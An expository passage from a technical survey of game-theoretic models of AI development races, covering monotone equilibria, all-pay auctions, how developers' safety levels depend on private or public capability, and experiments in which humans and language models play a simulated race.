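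The relabelling is safe but unnecessary when types are independent. A developer's beliefs about its rival then don't depend on its own type, so single crossing holds whenever its payoff is supermodular in its own action and type, whether the actions are complements or substitutes. The relabelling would be useful when types are dependent, but it may not be valid in that case.

A monotone equilibrium may exist even when developers' capabilities are correlated. The example has an equilibrium in which one developer always runs the programme and the other never does, and this is monotone because constant strategies count as monotone. But there is no equilibrium in which each developer runs the programme exactly when it is strong.

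Reversal also fails with three developers whose actions are all substitutes, because reversing one developer's actions leaves the other two as substitutes for each other. It fails again when one developer wants to match its rival and the other wants to differ, like the leader and the laggard in the earlier example with public capabilities, because reversing one side's actions only swaps which one wants to match.

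### Who pays for the effort

Races also differ in whether the losers pay. At enmity 1 the running example works like a first-price auction, in which only the winner pays its bid. In an *all-pay auction*, the highest bidder wins but everyone pays. A race in chips, staff and training runs is similar, because the losers can't recover the money they spent. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, note that economists have used the all-pay auction to model arms races and lobbying. Recklessness can work the same way, if a laboratory's carelessness with its internal systems may harm it before anyone has won.

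Athey's Theorem 7 lists the assumptions under which each format satisfies the single-crossing condition. With *private values*, a developer's own type determines how much it values winning. In this case, the first-price format allows affiliated types if bidders are not too fond of risk, while for the all-pay format Athey requires independent types and bidders who do not like risk. If a rival's information also affects the value of winning, Athey still requires independent types for the all-pay format, but allows any affiliated types for the first-price format if there are only two bidders.

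To see why the formats differ, suppose that winning is worth 2 to a strong developer and 1 to a weak one, and that a developer and its rival have the same strength 80 per cent of the time. The rival bids 0.5 if it is weak and 0.9 if it is strong. A bid of 0.6 beats only a weak rival, so a strong developer bidding 0.6 wins 20 per cent of the time, and a weak developer making the same bid wins 80 per cent.

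| Expected payoff from bidding 0.6 | Strong developer | Weak developer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner pays | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Everyone pays | −0.20 | 0.20 |

When everyone pays, single crossing fails because the weak developer prefers bidding 0.6 to bidding nothing, while the strong developer prefers to bid nothing. The strong developer expects a strong rival, so it would pay the full 0.6 for only a small increase in its chance of winning. When only the winner pays, expecting a strong rival also lowers the expected payment. The payoff is then the chance of winning times the gain from winning, so proportional changes in that chance matter. Raising the bid from 0.6 to just above 0.9 multiplies the strong developer's chance of winning by five and the weak developer's by only 1.25.

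Bids in a first-price auction are still not complements. Reny observes that a bidder might raise its bid if its opponent bids slightly more at high values, but lower it if the opponent bids much more, because it would rather win less often at a lower price.

When everyone pays, the strong developer in the table would do better to bid just above 0.9 and win for certain. A failure of single crossing therefore does not show that strong developers hold back in equilibrium.

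### A race with sunk effort

Chi, Murto and Välimäki (2019) give an exact test for this in *All-pay auctions with affiliated binary signals*. Suppose the prizes stay the same, each developer is equally likely to be strong or weak, and their types match with probability ρ. The types are affiliated if ρ is at least one half.

With only two types, many developers share each type and a predictable effort would be easy to beat, so developers randomise. "Monotone" now means that a strong developer never makes less effort than a weak one. In such an equilibrium, weak developers randomise between 0 and some maximum, and strong developers randomise from that maximum upwards. A weak developer at the maximum beats every weak rival and no strong one, so it wins a prize of 1 with probability ρ. Its expected payoff there must equal its payoff from zero effort, which is 0, so the maximum is ρ.

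A strong developer that makes an effort of ρ also beats every weak rival, but it meets one with probability only 1 − ρ. Its expected payoff is 2(1 − ρ) − ρ. If this is negative, it would rather make no effort at all, and the monotone equilibrium collapses. The test is therefore

2(1 − ρ) ≥ ρ,

which fails once ρ exceeds 2/3. Chi and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium (one in which both developers follow the same rule) and that it is monotone if and only if the test holds. Solving for it at several values of ρ gives:

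| ρ | Efforts of weak developers | Efforts of strong developers | Strong developer's expected payoff | Chance that a weak developer beats a strong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.8 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.86 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0 to 0.94 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 21% |

At ρ = 0.8, a strong developer still exerts more effort on average than a weak one, 1.14 against 0.43. But it sometimes exerts almost none, and it earns nothing on average from being strong. Chi and colleagues show that competition uses up the whole value of the prize in this way whenever the symmetric equilibrium is not monotone.

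If only the winner paid, the symmetric equilibrium would be monotone at every ρ below 1. At ρ = 0.8, weak developers would bid 1, while strong developers would bid between 1 and 1.8 and each expect to gain 0.2.

Krishna and Morgan's condition, derived for continuous signals, gives the same threshold. It requires the expected value of the prize given both signals, multiplied by the density of the strongest rival's signal given one's own, to rise with one's own signal at every level of the rival's. With two types and two developers, this product against a weak rival is 2(1 − ρ) for a strong developer and ρ for a weak one. Against a strong rival, it is 2ρ for a strong developer and 1 − ρ for a weak one, and the strong developer's product is always larger when types are affiliated. The condition can therefore fail only against a weak rival, and that comparison is the test above. The condition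 is sufficient in Krishna and Morgan's setting, and in the two-type race it is also necessary for a symmetric monotone equilibrium.

So Athey's independence requirement is stronger than necessary in a symmetric race with sunk effort. Signals can be affiliated, but not "too affiliated", in Krishna and Morgan's phrase, and the limit depends on how much the prize is worth. If it were worth 10 to a strong developer instead of 2, the equilibrium would be monotone up to a ρ of about 0.91.

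They also describe an example by Weber in which two bidders' signals are either both between 0 and 1 or both between 1 and 2, with the pair uniformly distributed within each square. A bidder with a signal just below 1 knows that its rival's signal is almost surely lower, so it bids high and almost surely wins. A bidder with a signal just above 1 knows that its rival's is almost surely higher, so it bids almost nothing. An AI race could look like this if capability depended heavily on a single technique that every developer either had or lacked.

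In a *war of attrition*, developers keep spending until one gives up, so the winner spends only as much as the loser. Krishna and Morgan's condition for a monotone equilibrium is stricter here than for the all-pay auction, so any setting that meets it also meets the all-pay condition.

### More developers and unlike developers

Adding developers can break a monotone equilibrium in a race with sunk effort. Suppose conditions in the field are equally likely to be good or bad, and each developer is independently strong with probability 75 per cent in good conditions and 25 per cent in bad ones. With more than two developers, the test of Chi and colleagues uses the chance of having no strong rival, multiplied by the value of the prize.

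With two developers, that chance is 37.5 per cent for a strong developer and 62.5 per cent for a weak one. Since 2 × 0.375 is more than 0.625, the equilibrium is monotone. With three, the chances are 18.75 and 43.75 per cent, and the test fails. For the equilibrium to be monotone with any number of developers, the prize would have to be worth at least three times as much to a strong developer as to a weak one. When it is not worth enough, a weak developer still has a real chance of winning no matter how many strong rivals enter. If the prize is worth the same to everyone and developers differ only in their information about its value, the equilibrium always stops being monotone once there are enough developers.

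*Optimal Disclosure of Value Distribution Information in All-pay Auctions* (Lu and Wang, 2019) studies two players who do not know which of two distributions their values come from. It likewise finds that a monotone equilibrium arises when the ratio of the high value to the low one is above a cutoff.

These results assume that developers are alike before they learn their types, but an AI company and a state laboratory may have quite different ranges of capability. Amann and Leininger (1996) proved that the all-pay auction has exactly one equilibrium when two bidders differ in this way and have private values. *Monotone equilibrium of two-bidder all-pay auctions Redux* (Lu and Parreiras, 2017) extends the analysis to correlated signals and to prizes whose value depends on both bidders' information. It gives conditions for a unique monotone equilibrium and shows how to construct it. In that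 equilibrium, if the distribution of each bidder's own signal is held fixed, who wins depends only on how the bidders' values vary with their signals.

Siegel (2014), in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with interdependent valuations*, finds a unique equilibrium for two asymmetric bidders with a finite set of correlated signals, and constructs it by a method that a computer can carry out. According to Chi and colleagues, this equilibrium is monotone because Siegel imposes a condition that guarantees it. Siegel also shows that perfect correlation eliminates the bidders' gains, which is the extreme case of what happens in the two-type race when ρ is above 2/3.

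Much less is known about what happens when monotonicity fails. According to Chi and colleagues, Rentschler and Turocy's *Two-bidder all-pay auctions with interdependent valuations, including the highly competitive case* (2015) provides an algorithm that computes both monotone and non-monotone symmetric equilibria for two bidders, and Lu and Parreiras work through one example of a non-monotone equilibrium. *An Analysis of the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Common Values* studies a prize worth the same unknown amount to both bidders. When monotonicity fails in that game, there are several symmetric equilibria, but each type gets the same payoff in all of them. Such a model can therefore predict a strong developer's payoff without predicting its effort.

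Developers who differ from one another are easier to handle in races where only the winner pays. Theorem 7 does not cover first-price auctions with more than two asymmetric bidders, affiliated signals, and values that depend on other bidders' information. Reny and Zamir (2004) cover this case in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*. They show that single crossing can fail only when bidders tie at a winning bid or when a bid is so high that the bidder would do better to stay out.

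Bids worse than staying out cause no problem, since nobody would choose them. To exclude ties, Reny and Zamir give the bidders separate grids of possible bids, so that one might bid 0.30 or 0.32 and another 0.31 or 0.33, and then make the grids finer. This gives an equilibrium in which every bidder's bid rises with its signal, although there is generally no formula for the bids. However, each signal must be a single number, and Reny and Zamir give an example suggesting that the result does not extend to signals with several parts, such as a developer's capability and caution.

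## The race solved: how safety rises with private capability

In the original AI race, the equilibrium under private information fits on one line. Armstrong and colleagues find that a developer of capability x chooses the safety level

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),

where n is the number of developers and e is enmity. If the formula gives more than 1, the developer chooses complete safety. With two developers and enmity 1, each sets its safety to half its capability.

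### Deriving the rule

Armstrong and colleagues look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which every developer follows the same rule s(x). They assume that the score, x − s(x), rises with capability, so the most capable developer always wins. A developer of capability x therefore wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1), the chance that all n − 1 rivals are less capable.

Suppose this developer cuts its safety by a small amount ε, which raises its score by ε. Scores rise by 1 − s′(x) per unit of capability, where s′(x) is the slope of the rule. The developer now also beats rivals whose capability exceeds its own by up to ε/(1 − s′(x)), so its chance of winning rises by

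ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / [(1 − s′(x))μ^(n−1)].

The rivals that the developer overtakes have almost the same capability as it does, and so almost the same safety level s. Beating one of them is worth s and losing to it is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win adds es to the developer's payoff. But its technology is now more dangerous in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its payoff by ε(x/μ)^(n−1).

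In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost. Cancelling the common factors leaves

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

If safety is a fixed share a of capability, this becomes e(n − 1)a = 1 − a, so a = 1/(en − e + 1). The equation has other solutions, but in all of them safety goes to plus or minus infinity as capability approaches 0. Negative safety is impossible, and the weakest developers would not choose high safety because they almost never win and so lose almost nothing by cutting it.

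This shows only that small changes in safety don't help. To rule out large changes, suppose a developer of capability x takes the score that the rule assigns to capability z. Below the cap on safety, its gain from raising z slightly is proportional to z^(n−2)(x − z), which is positive when z is below x and negative when z is above it. The developer therefore does best by taking the score assigned to its own capability. For example, with two developers, enmity 1 and μ = 1, a developer of capability 0.6 chooses safety 0.3, wins 60 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.18. With safety of either 0.2 or 0.4, its expected payoff would be 0.16.

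The rule gives these safety levels:

| Capability | Two developers, e = 0.5 | Two developers, e = 1 | Five developers, e = 0.5 | Five developers, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum capability μ does not appear in the rule. A developer's safety matters to it only when it wins, and if it wins, its rivals' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and its own, whatever the value of μ. But μ affects the risk of disaster, because it determines how often the winner is weak.

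The formula breaks down when enmity is exactly 0, because it would set safety equal to capability. Every developer with a capability below 1 would then have the same score, which contradicts the assumption that scores rise with capability. When enmity is 0, nobody minds who wins, and there is an equilibrium in which everyone is completely safe. With any positive enmity, this is no longer an equilibrium. The weakest developer would lose almost nothing by cutting its safety and would gain a little by overtaking its neighbours, who would then have to respond, and so on up the range of capabilities. With two developers and μ = 1, the chance of disaster tends to one third as enmity approaches 0. Making rivals a little friendlier therefore has a limited effect on weak developers in this race.

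### More developers

Averaging 1 − s(x) over the capability of the winner gives the chance of disaster. It is

1 − nμ / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]

if μ is below en − e + 1, and

(en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)μ^n]

otherwise. Some values are:

| Maximum capability μ | Two developers, e = 0.5 | Two developers, e = 1 | Five developers, e = 0.5 | Five developers, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
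| 3 | 8% | 15% | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% | 1% | 17% |

Adding developers usually makes the race more dangerous, but at enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, a race among five developers is safer than a race between two. Each developer is less careful when it has more rivals. But only weak developers take risks, and the most capable of five is less likely to be weak than the most capable of two. The second effect outweighs the first once μ exceeds about 3.8 at enmity 0.5, or about 7.3 at enmity 1.

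This benefit comes from assuming that each new developer brings a fresh draw of capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases total speed and the risk of doom if artificial general intelligence arrives. A new firm takes resources from the others, so it does not improve the odds that someone is strong. Which assumption fits better depends on whether a new laboratory brings new talent and chips into the field or takes them from existing laboratories.

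More resources also have different effects in the two models. In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, raising μ, which makes all developers more capable on average, reduces risk unless it is already zero. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner but may raise or lower risk. The effect on risk changes sign at a critical market size, beyond which firms race even though they expect to lose from achieving the technology.

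Their firms do not appear to have private information, since the summary of the model mentions none. Fudenberg and Koh group the model with the race of Armstrong and colleagues as a static game in which firms make once-and-for-all decisions, and they cite Emery-Xu and colleagues for incomplete information about capabilities. So the model addresses how market structure affects risk, but it has no types for a monotone strategy to depend on.

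### The race as an auction

The comparison with Athey's bidders showed that a race at enmity 1 has the same payoffs as a first-price auction. Capability is the value of the prize, the score is the bid, and safety is the surplus the winner keeps.

When n bidders have independent values distributed uniformly from 0, a bidder with value x bids (n − 1)x/n in the standard equilibrium and keeps x/n if they win. The race's rule gives the same safety level, x/n, at enmity 1. When ten bidders compete for a painting, the winner keeps a tenth of what it is worth to them and the seller collects the rest. In the race, developers use up the rest trying to beat one another, so nobody collects it, and the public bears much of the resulting risk.

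When enmity is below 1, losing is less bad for developers, so they give up less safety to win. The formula depends on the number of developers n and the enmity e only through e(n − 1), which acts as an effective number of rivals. Five developers at enmity 0.5 therefore follow the same rule as three at enmity 1. The chance of disaster still differs between these two races, because the best of five developers is usually more capable than the best of three.

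### Why the score rises with capability

The derivation assumed that a team's score rises with its capability. Armstrong and colleagues argue in a footnote that a more capable team could not have a lower chance of winning, because it would then voluntarily destroy part of its capability. This is a sensible reason to look for an equilibrium with a rising score, but it does not prove that every equilibrium has one, as the single-crossing argument does.

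Take any strategies for the rivals, and let P(b) be the chance that a score of b wins. The developer's expected payoff is

(x − b)P(b) + L(b),

where L(b) is the expected value of losing, which is 1 − e times the winner's safety, averaged over the races the developer loses. If capabilities are independent, neither P nor L depends on x. The gain from raising the score from b to b′ is then

x[P(b′) − P(b)] + terms that do not contain x.

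A higher score never lowers the chance of winning, so the gain from raising the score never falls as capability rises. The payoff is therefore supermodular in score and capability, and single crossing holds at every level of enmity.

The argument did not assume that rivals use monotone strategies, so it proves more than Athey's condition requires. In any equilibrium, a stronger developer never chooses a lower score than a weaker one, apart from developers with no chance of winning. This holds even though safety must stay between 0 and 1, because if a stronger developer chose a lower score than a weaker one, each could have chosen the other's score and kept its safety within that range.

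When capabilities are correlated, a developer's own capability x affects what it expects of its rivals, so P and L both depend on x. At enmity 1, L is zero and affiliation is enough for single crossing, as in Athey's Theorem 7. At lower enmity, a strong developer may expect a careful rival and so mind losing less.

Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and that the rival has either capability 0.4 and safety 0.1, or capability 1 and safety 0.6. Its scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so they rise with its capability. The developer has capability 0.6 or 0.7, and each player is at the higher of its two levels exactly when the other is 90 per cent of the time. It chooses between a score of 0.45, which always wins, and 0.2, which always loses:

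| | Capability 0.6 | Capability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from winning | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| Payoff from losing | 0.075 | 0.275 |

The developer prefers to win when its capability is low, but when its capability is high it prefers to lose to a rival that is probably much safer. Single crossing therefore fails, even though the capabilities are affiliated and the rival's strategy is monotone. The example requires a rival that can be far more capable than the developer ever is, which is not unusual when a start-up races a market leader. A modeller who combines correlated capabilities with enmity below 1 therefore has to check single crossing again.

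### Why safety may not

A rising score does not guarantee rising safety, because a stronger developer may put all its extra capability into its score, or even cut its safety.

At enmity 1 there is a simple test. A developer that maximises (x − b)P(b) chooses the score at which

x − b = P(b)/P′(b),

where P′ is the slope of P. The left-hand side is its safety. Stronger developers choose higher scores, so safety rises with capability if P/P′ rises with the score. This is what it means for P to be log-concave, that is, for its logarithm to rise ever more slowly. When P is log-concave, each further increase in score brings a smaller percentage increase in the chance of winning, so a strong developer has less reason to push its score up.

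In the uniform race, P(b) is proportional to b^(n−1), which is log-concave. The condition can fail when the field has two tiers. Suppose there are two developers, each equally likely to be a laggard, with a capability spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, or a leader, with a capability spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. At enmity 1, the symmetric equilibrium gives:

| Capability | Safety | Score | Chance of winning |
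|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 75% |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 100% |

As capability rises, the score never falls, but safety drops from 0.60 to 0.45 across the leading group. A developer of capability 0.8 beats every laggard and has almost no chance against another leader, so it can be careful. Leaders with higher capability have many rivals of nearly equal strength, and can beat a lot of them with a small increase in score. The claim that weaker developers cut more corners is still true here when comparing a laggard with a leader, but it is false among the leaders.

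Safety rises over the whole range of capability, at any level of enmity, if the cumulative distribution of capability is log-concave, as it is for uniform and normal distributions. Because this condition concerns how capability is distributed, an observer who knows only that the game has a monotone equilibrium cannot conclude that stronger laboratories are safer. The action that is monotone in capability may not be safety.

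### Races with an element of luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the result to two states in a race where the higher score does not always win. They prove in Lemma 1 that, under private information, the score strictly rises with capability in every equilibrium. The payoff argument above applies here because a higher score still improves the chance of winning, even though luck changes the shape of P.

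Their Proposition 2 then gives a unique symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies. Safety is the smaller of 1 and

∫F(c)^e dc / F(x)^e,

where the integral runs over all values of c up to x. Here F is the cumulative distribution of a state's capability after adding the luck of the race. As decisiveness grows without limit, the luck disappears, F(x) becomes x/μ, and the formula becomes x/(1 + e), the original rule for two developers.

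The formula is only approximate at finite decisiveness. The proof, in the working-paper version, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, treats the rival's capability plus luck as the rival's type, as if the rival saw its luck before choosing its safety. In the race, luck arrives after both states have chosen.

The gap between the formula and the actual equilibrium can be large. Suppose that decisiveness is 5, enmity is 1 and the range of capabilities is so narrow that the two states are practically equal. Each then wins half the time, and a state that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by 1.25ε. Balancing this against the added danger gives an equilibrium safety of 0.4, while the formula gives about 0.28. Lemma 1 does not depend on the formula, so the score still rises with capability, but numerical estimates of risk from Proposition 2 need more caution.

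Emery-Xu and colleagues report that safety also rises with capability in this equilibrium. This follows from the formula because adding this kind of luck to a uniformly distributed capability leaves F log-concave.

An extension of the model drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. In some races the loser also runs dangerous tests, so the winner's safety counts for between half and all of the total, and the loser's safety counts for the rest. The score still strictly rises with capability (Lemma 2), but if enmity is low enough and the loser's share is large enough, the weakest states choose complete safety and moderately strong states become the most dangerous. A weak state expects to lose, so it gains little by racing, while its own precautions still lower the risk of a disaster that would hurt it. Which states cut corners can therefore depend on whose tests can cause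 harm, even though the score rises with capability in either case.

### Do players who are behind take more risks?

Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States expanded its programme rapidly. The United States discovered the mistake in 1961, when it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the prediction that a state which thinks it is weak will race harder. But it shows a rapid build-up more clearly than any loss of precaution, and a single case chosen to illustrate a model is weak evidence for that model.

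*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the source of the payoffs in the earlier example of complements, provides experimental evidence. Participants recruited online played in pairs as companies in a race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

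The player who had gone further won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players split the prize. A winning or tied player then risked losing everything it had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had developed unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

The two preregistered predictions failed. Players played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they developed unsafely. The findings about race position come from exploratory regressions on 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, made by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

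In the fullest regression, when both players had just developed safely, each step of lead lowered the odds of unsafe development by about 26 per cent. This estimate is fragile, because its p-value rises from 0.048 to 0.113 if the regression leaves out the player's first move. The sign also depends on what the player did last. If the player had just developed unsafely against a safe rival, the same coefficients imply that each step of lead *raised* the odds by about 19 per cent. The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore stronger than these estimates support.

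The rival's last move was a better predictor. For a player who was level and had just been safe, the odds of developing unsafely were about 80 per cent higher if the rival had just done so. Players seem to be matching a rival's recklessness more than responding to their own weakness. The regressions show only associations, however, because the earlier history of a race shapes both players' moves.

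The experiment could not test the rule s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), because players had no private capability and saw both positions, both accumulated risks and each other's last move. It tests how people respond to knowing that they are behind. All players started level and could pull ahead only by developing unsafely more often than their rival, whereas in the solved race the lead comes from capability and the winner is the safest developer. A direct test would give each player a random private capability, ask for one choice of safety, and compare the choices with the rule.

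Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same two-player game with seven language models, collecting 60 sequences of play from each. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe development ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for humans. In several models, the effect of race position was weak or had the opposite sign to the human estimate.

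They also ran races with three to five players, in which position had no consistent effect even within one model. The prompts either said nothing about the character of the company's executive or assigned one of six attitudes to risk. For GPT-5-nano, the rates of unsafe development were:

| Position before the round | No persona | Two highest risk levels |
|---|---|---|
| Leading or tied for the lead | 19.7% | 63.2% |
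| In between | 30.4% | 54.3% |
| Last | 33.1% | 50.2% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as the human study's main finding would suggest, but when given a risk-taking persona it took more when it was ahead. As in the human experiment, players reached these positions through their own moves, so position may not have caused the differences.

A model can also produce a plausible choice without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 685 questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7 per cent. The other seven models may not share this small model's errors. But the equilibrium assumes that developers can weigh a small change in safety against a small change in the chance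 of winning, and a player that cannot calculate an expected payoff is a poor test of that assumption.

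## Public against private capability: which race is more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues show that when all developers' capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up and e is enmity. The winner's safety therefore depends on its lead rather than its absolute capability.

Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up is weaker by Δ, so it can match the leader's score only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning is then worth s − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. It prefers to lose as long as

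s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, which is Δ/e. With enmity e = 0.5 and a lead of Δ = 0.2, that level is 0.4. The runner-up could then match the leader's score with safety 0.2, but it also gets 0.2 by losing, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up could match its score with safety 0.3 and would get only 0.25 by losing, so it would overtake.

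At the limit the two scores are equal, so the model needs a rule that the leader wins ties. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach the same result without this rule. When luck plays some part, their public race has exactly one pure equilibrium. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety in that equilibrium tends to Δ/e and the runner-up's to (1 − e)Δ/e.

When capabilities are public, being highly capable does not make a developer act more safely against a close rival. At enmity 1, developers with capabilities of 5 and 4.9 race as recklessly as developers with 0.3 and 0.2, and the winner's safety is 0.1 in both cases. Under private information, a developer of capability 5 with one rival would choose complete safety.

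### The three regimes compared

With no information, all n developers choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the maximum capability, and each extra win is worth es. The cut also lowers its payoff by ε in the races it would have won anyway, or by ε/n on average. Setting the gain, esε/μ, equal to the loss, ε/n, gives s = μ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

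For two developers, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for the chance of disaster reduce to:

| Regime | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No information | 1 − μ/(2e) if μ is below 2e, otherwise 0 |
| Private | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) if μ is below 1 + e, otherwise (1 + e)²/(3μ²) |
| Public | 1 − μ/(3e) if μ is below e, otherwise e/μ − e²/(3μ²) |

Some values are:

| Enmity | Maximum capability μ | No information | Private | Public |
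|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% |

In this race, private information is always at least as risky as no information. Under private information, the strongest developer chooses a safety level of μ/(en − e + 1). This is at most μ/(en), the level each developer chooses with no information, because enmity e is at most 1. Every other developer chooses less safety than the strongest, or the same if both are at the cap. So no developer is more careful than it would be with no information.

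A strong developer is no more careful when it knows its own capability than when it doesn't. With two developers at enmity 1, the strongest type always wins, so the added risk from a cut in safety lowers its expected payoff twice as much as it would for a developer that wins half the time. But safety rises with capability under private information, which squeezes everyone's scores into half the range, so the same cut also overtakes twice as many possible rivals. The two effects cancel. A weak developer faces the same crowding but wins less often, so it has less to lose and cuts its safety further.

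*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the later journal article, uses the same comparison with the strongest type for races with luck. It also claims that no information is at least as safe as public information, but gives plots for a few parameter values instead of a proof. When the higher score always wins, the claim follows from the formulas above, since the average safety before the cap is μ/(2e) with no information and μ/(3e) with public information.

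### Where the sign comes from

When enmity is 1 and μ is at most 1, private and public information are equally dangerous. This is an instance of *revenue equivalence*, a result in auction theory. Under private information, the race works like a first-price auction. Under public information, it works like an open auction with rising bids, which ends when the bidder with the second-highest valuation drops out. The winner pays that valuation and keeps the difference between it and their own, much as the leader in the race uses its lead for safety.

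By revenue equivalence, both auctions leave the winner with the same average surplus under standard assumptions, including independent values. In the race, the surplus is safety. The best of n developers has an average capability of nμ/(n + 1) and, under private information, keeps 1/n of it as safety, which averages μ/(n + 1). The average lead over the runner-up is also μ/(n + 1).

The averages match, but individual races change a great deal. At enmity 1, a leader of capability 0.9 with one rival chooses safety 0.45 under private information. Under public information, it chooses 0.1 if its rival has capability 0.8 and 0.7 if its rival has capability 0.2. Disclosure makes the race safer whenever the laggard has less than half the leader's capability, which happens half the time when capabilities are uniformly distributed.

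Above μ = 1, the two regimes no longer tie, because safety is capped at 1. When μ is 2, the average lead is 0.667, but a quarter of leads are larger than 1. The part of a lead above 1 adds no safety, so average safety under public information is only 0.583. Under private information, the strongest possible developer reaches a safety level of exactly 1, so the cap has no effect and average safety stays at 0.667.

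The relative gap between the two risks grows as μ rises, and Armstrong and colleagues explain why. Under private information, a disaster requires a weak winner, so every developer must be weak. With two developers, the chance of that falls as 1/μ². Under public information, a disaster can happen when the top two developers are close in capability, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. At enmity 1 and μ = 10, the risk is about 1 per cent under private information and 10 per cent under public information.

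Lower enmity favours disclosure. A laggard that doesn't much mind losing won't try to overtake a safe leader, so halving enmity doubles the level of safety a leader can maintain with a given lead. Under private information, a developer never chooses a safety level above its own capability, however low enmity is. When μ is 1, the risk under private information therefore never falls below a third, while the risk under public information falls towards zero as enmity does.

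Together, these effects give a threshold value of μ for each level of enmity. Disclosure raises the risk when μ is above the threshold and lowers it when μ is below, except that at enmity 1 disclosure doesn't change the risk when μ is below the threshold.

| Enmity | Threshold for μ |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

If the threshold is at least 1 + e, which is the case for enmity up to about 0.62, it equals

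[(e + 1)² + e²] / (3e).

For higher enmity, it is e / [1 − ((1 − e)/(1 + e))^(1/3)]. Emery-Xu and colleagues print the first condition with a cube instead of the first square, as does the 2022 draft. The cube can't be right, because at enmity 1 it would make public information safer for every μ below 3, but at μ = 2 the risk is 41.7 per cent with public information and 33.3 per cent with private.

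Armstrong and colleagues conclude that one might encourage developers to share information about their capability when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement requires.

### Adding luck

All these results assume that the developer with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this assumption is unrealistic for a new technology, and their main result is that the case against disclosure depends on it.

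Luck matters most when rivals are evenly matched. If the higher score always wins, two developers who know they are equally capable drop all precautions, because each can win with a tiny cut in safety. With decisiveness m, a small cut of ε raises a developer's chance of winning by only mε/4. Each developer balances this gain against the added danger and chooses a safety level of 2/(em), capped at 1, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, safety is 0.22 when m is 10, 0.44 when m is 5, and complete when m is 2.

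Lower decisiveness has two opposing effects on risk. Laggards win more often, which raises the risk because they tend to be less careful. But cutting safety also improves a developer's chance of winning by less, so developers cut less. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the second effect is stronger under public information, where close rivals cause most of the danger and respond sharply to the weaker incentive. Under private information, a developer expects a gap between itself and its rival, so a little luck changes its incentives less.

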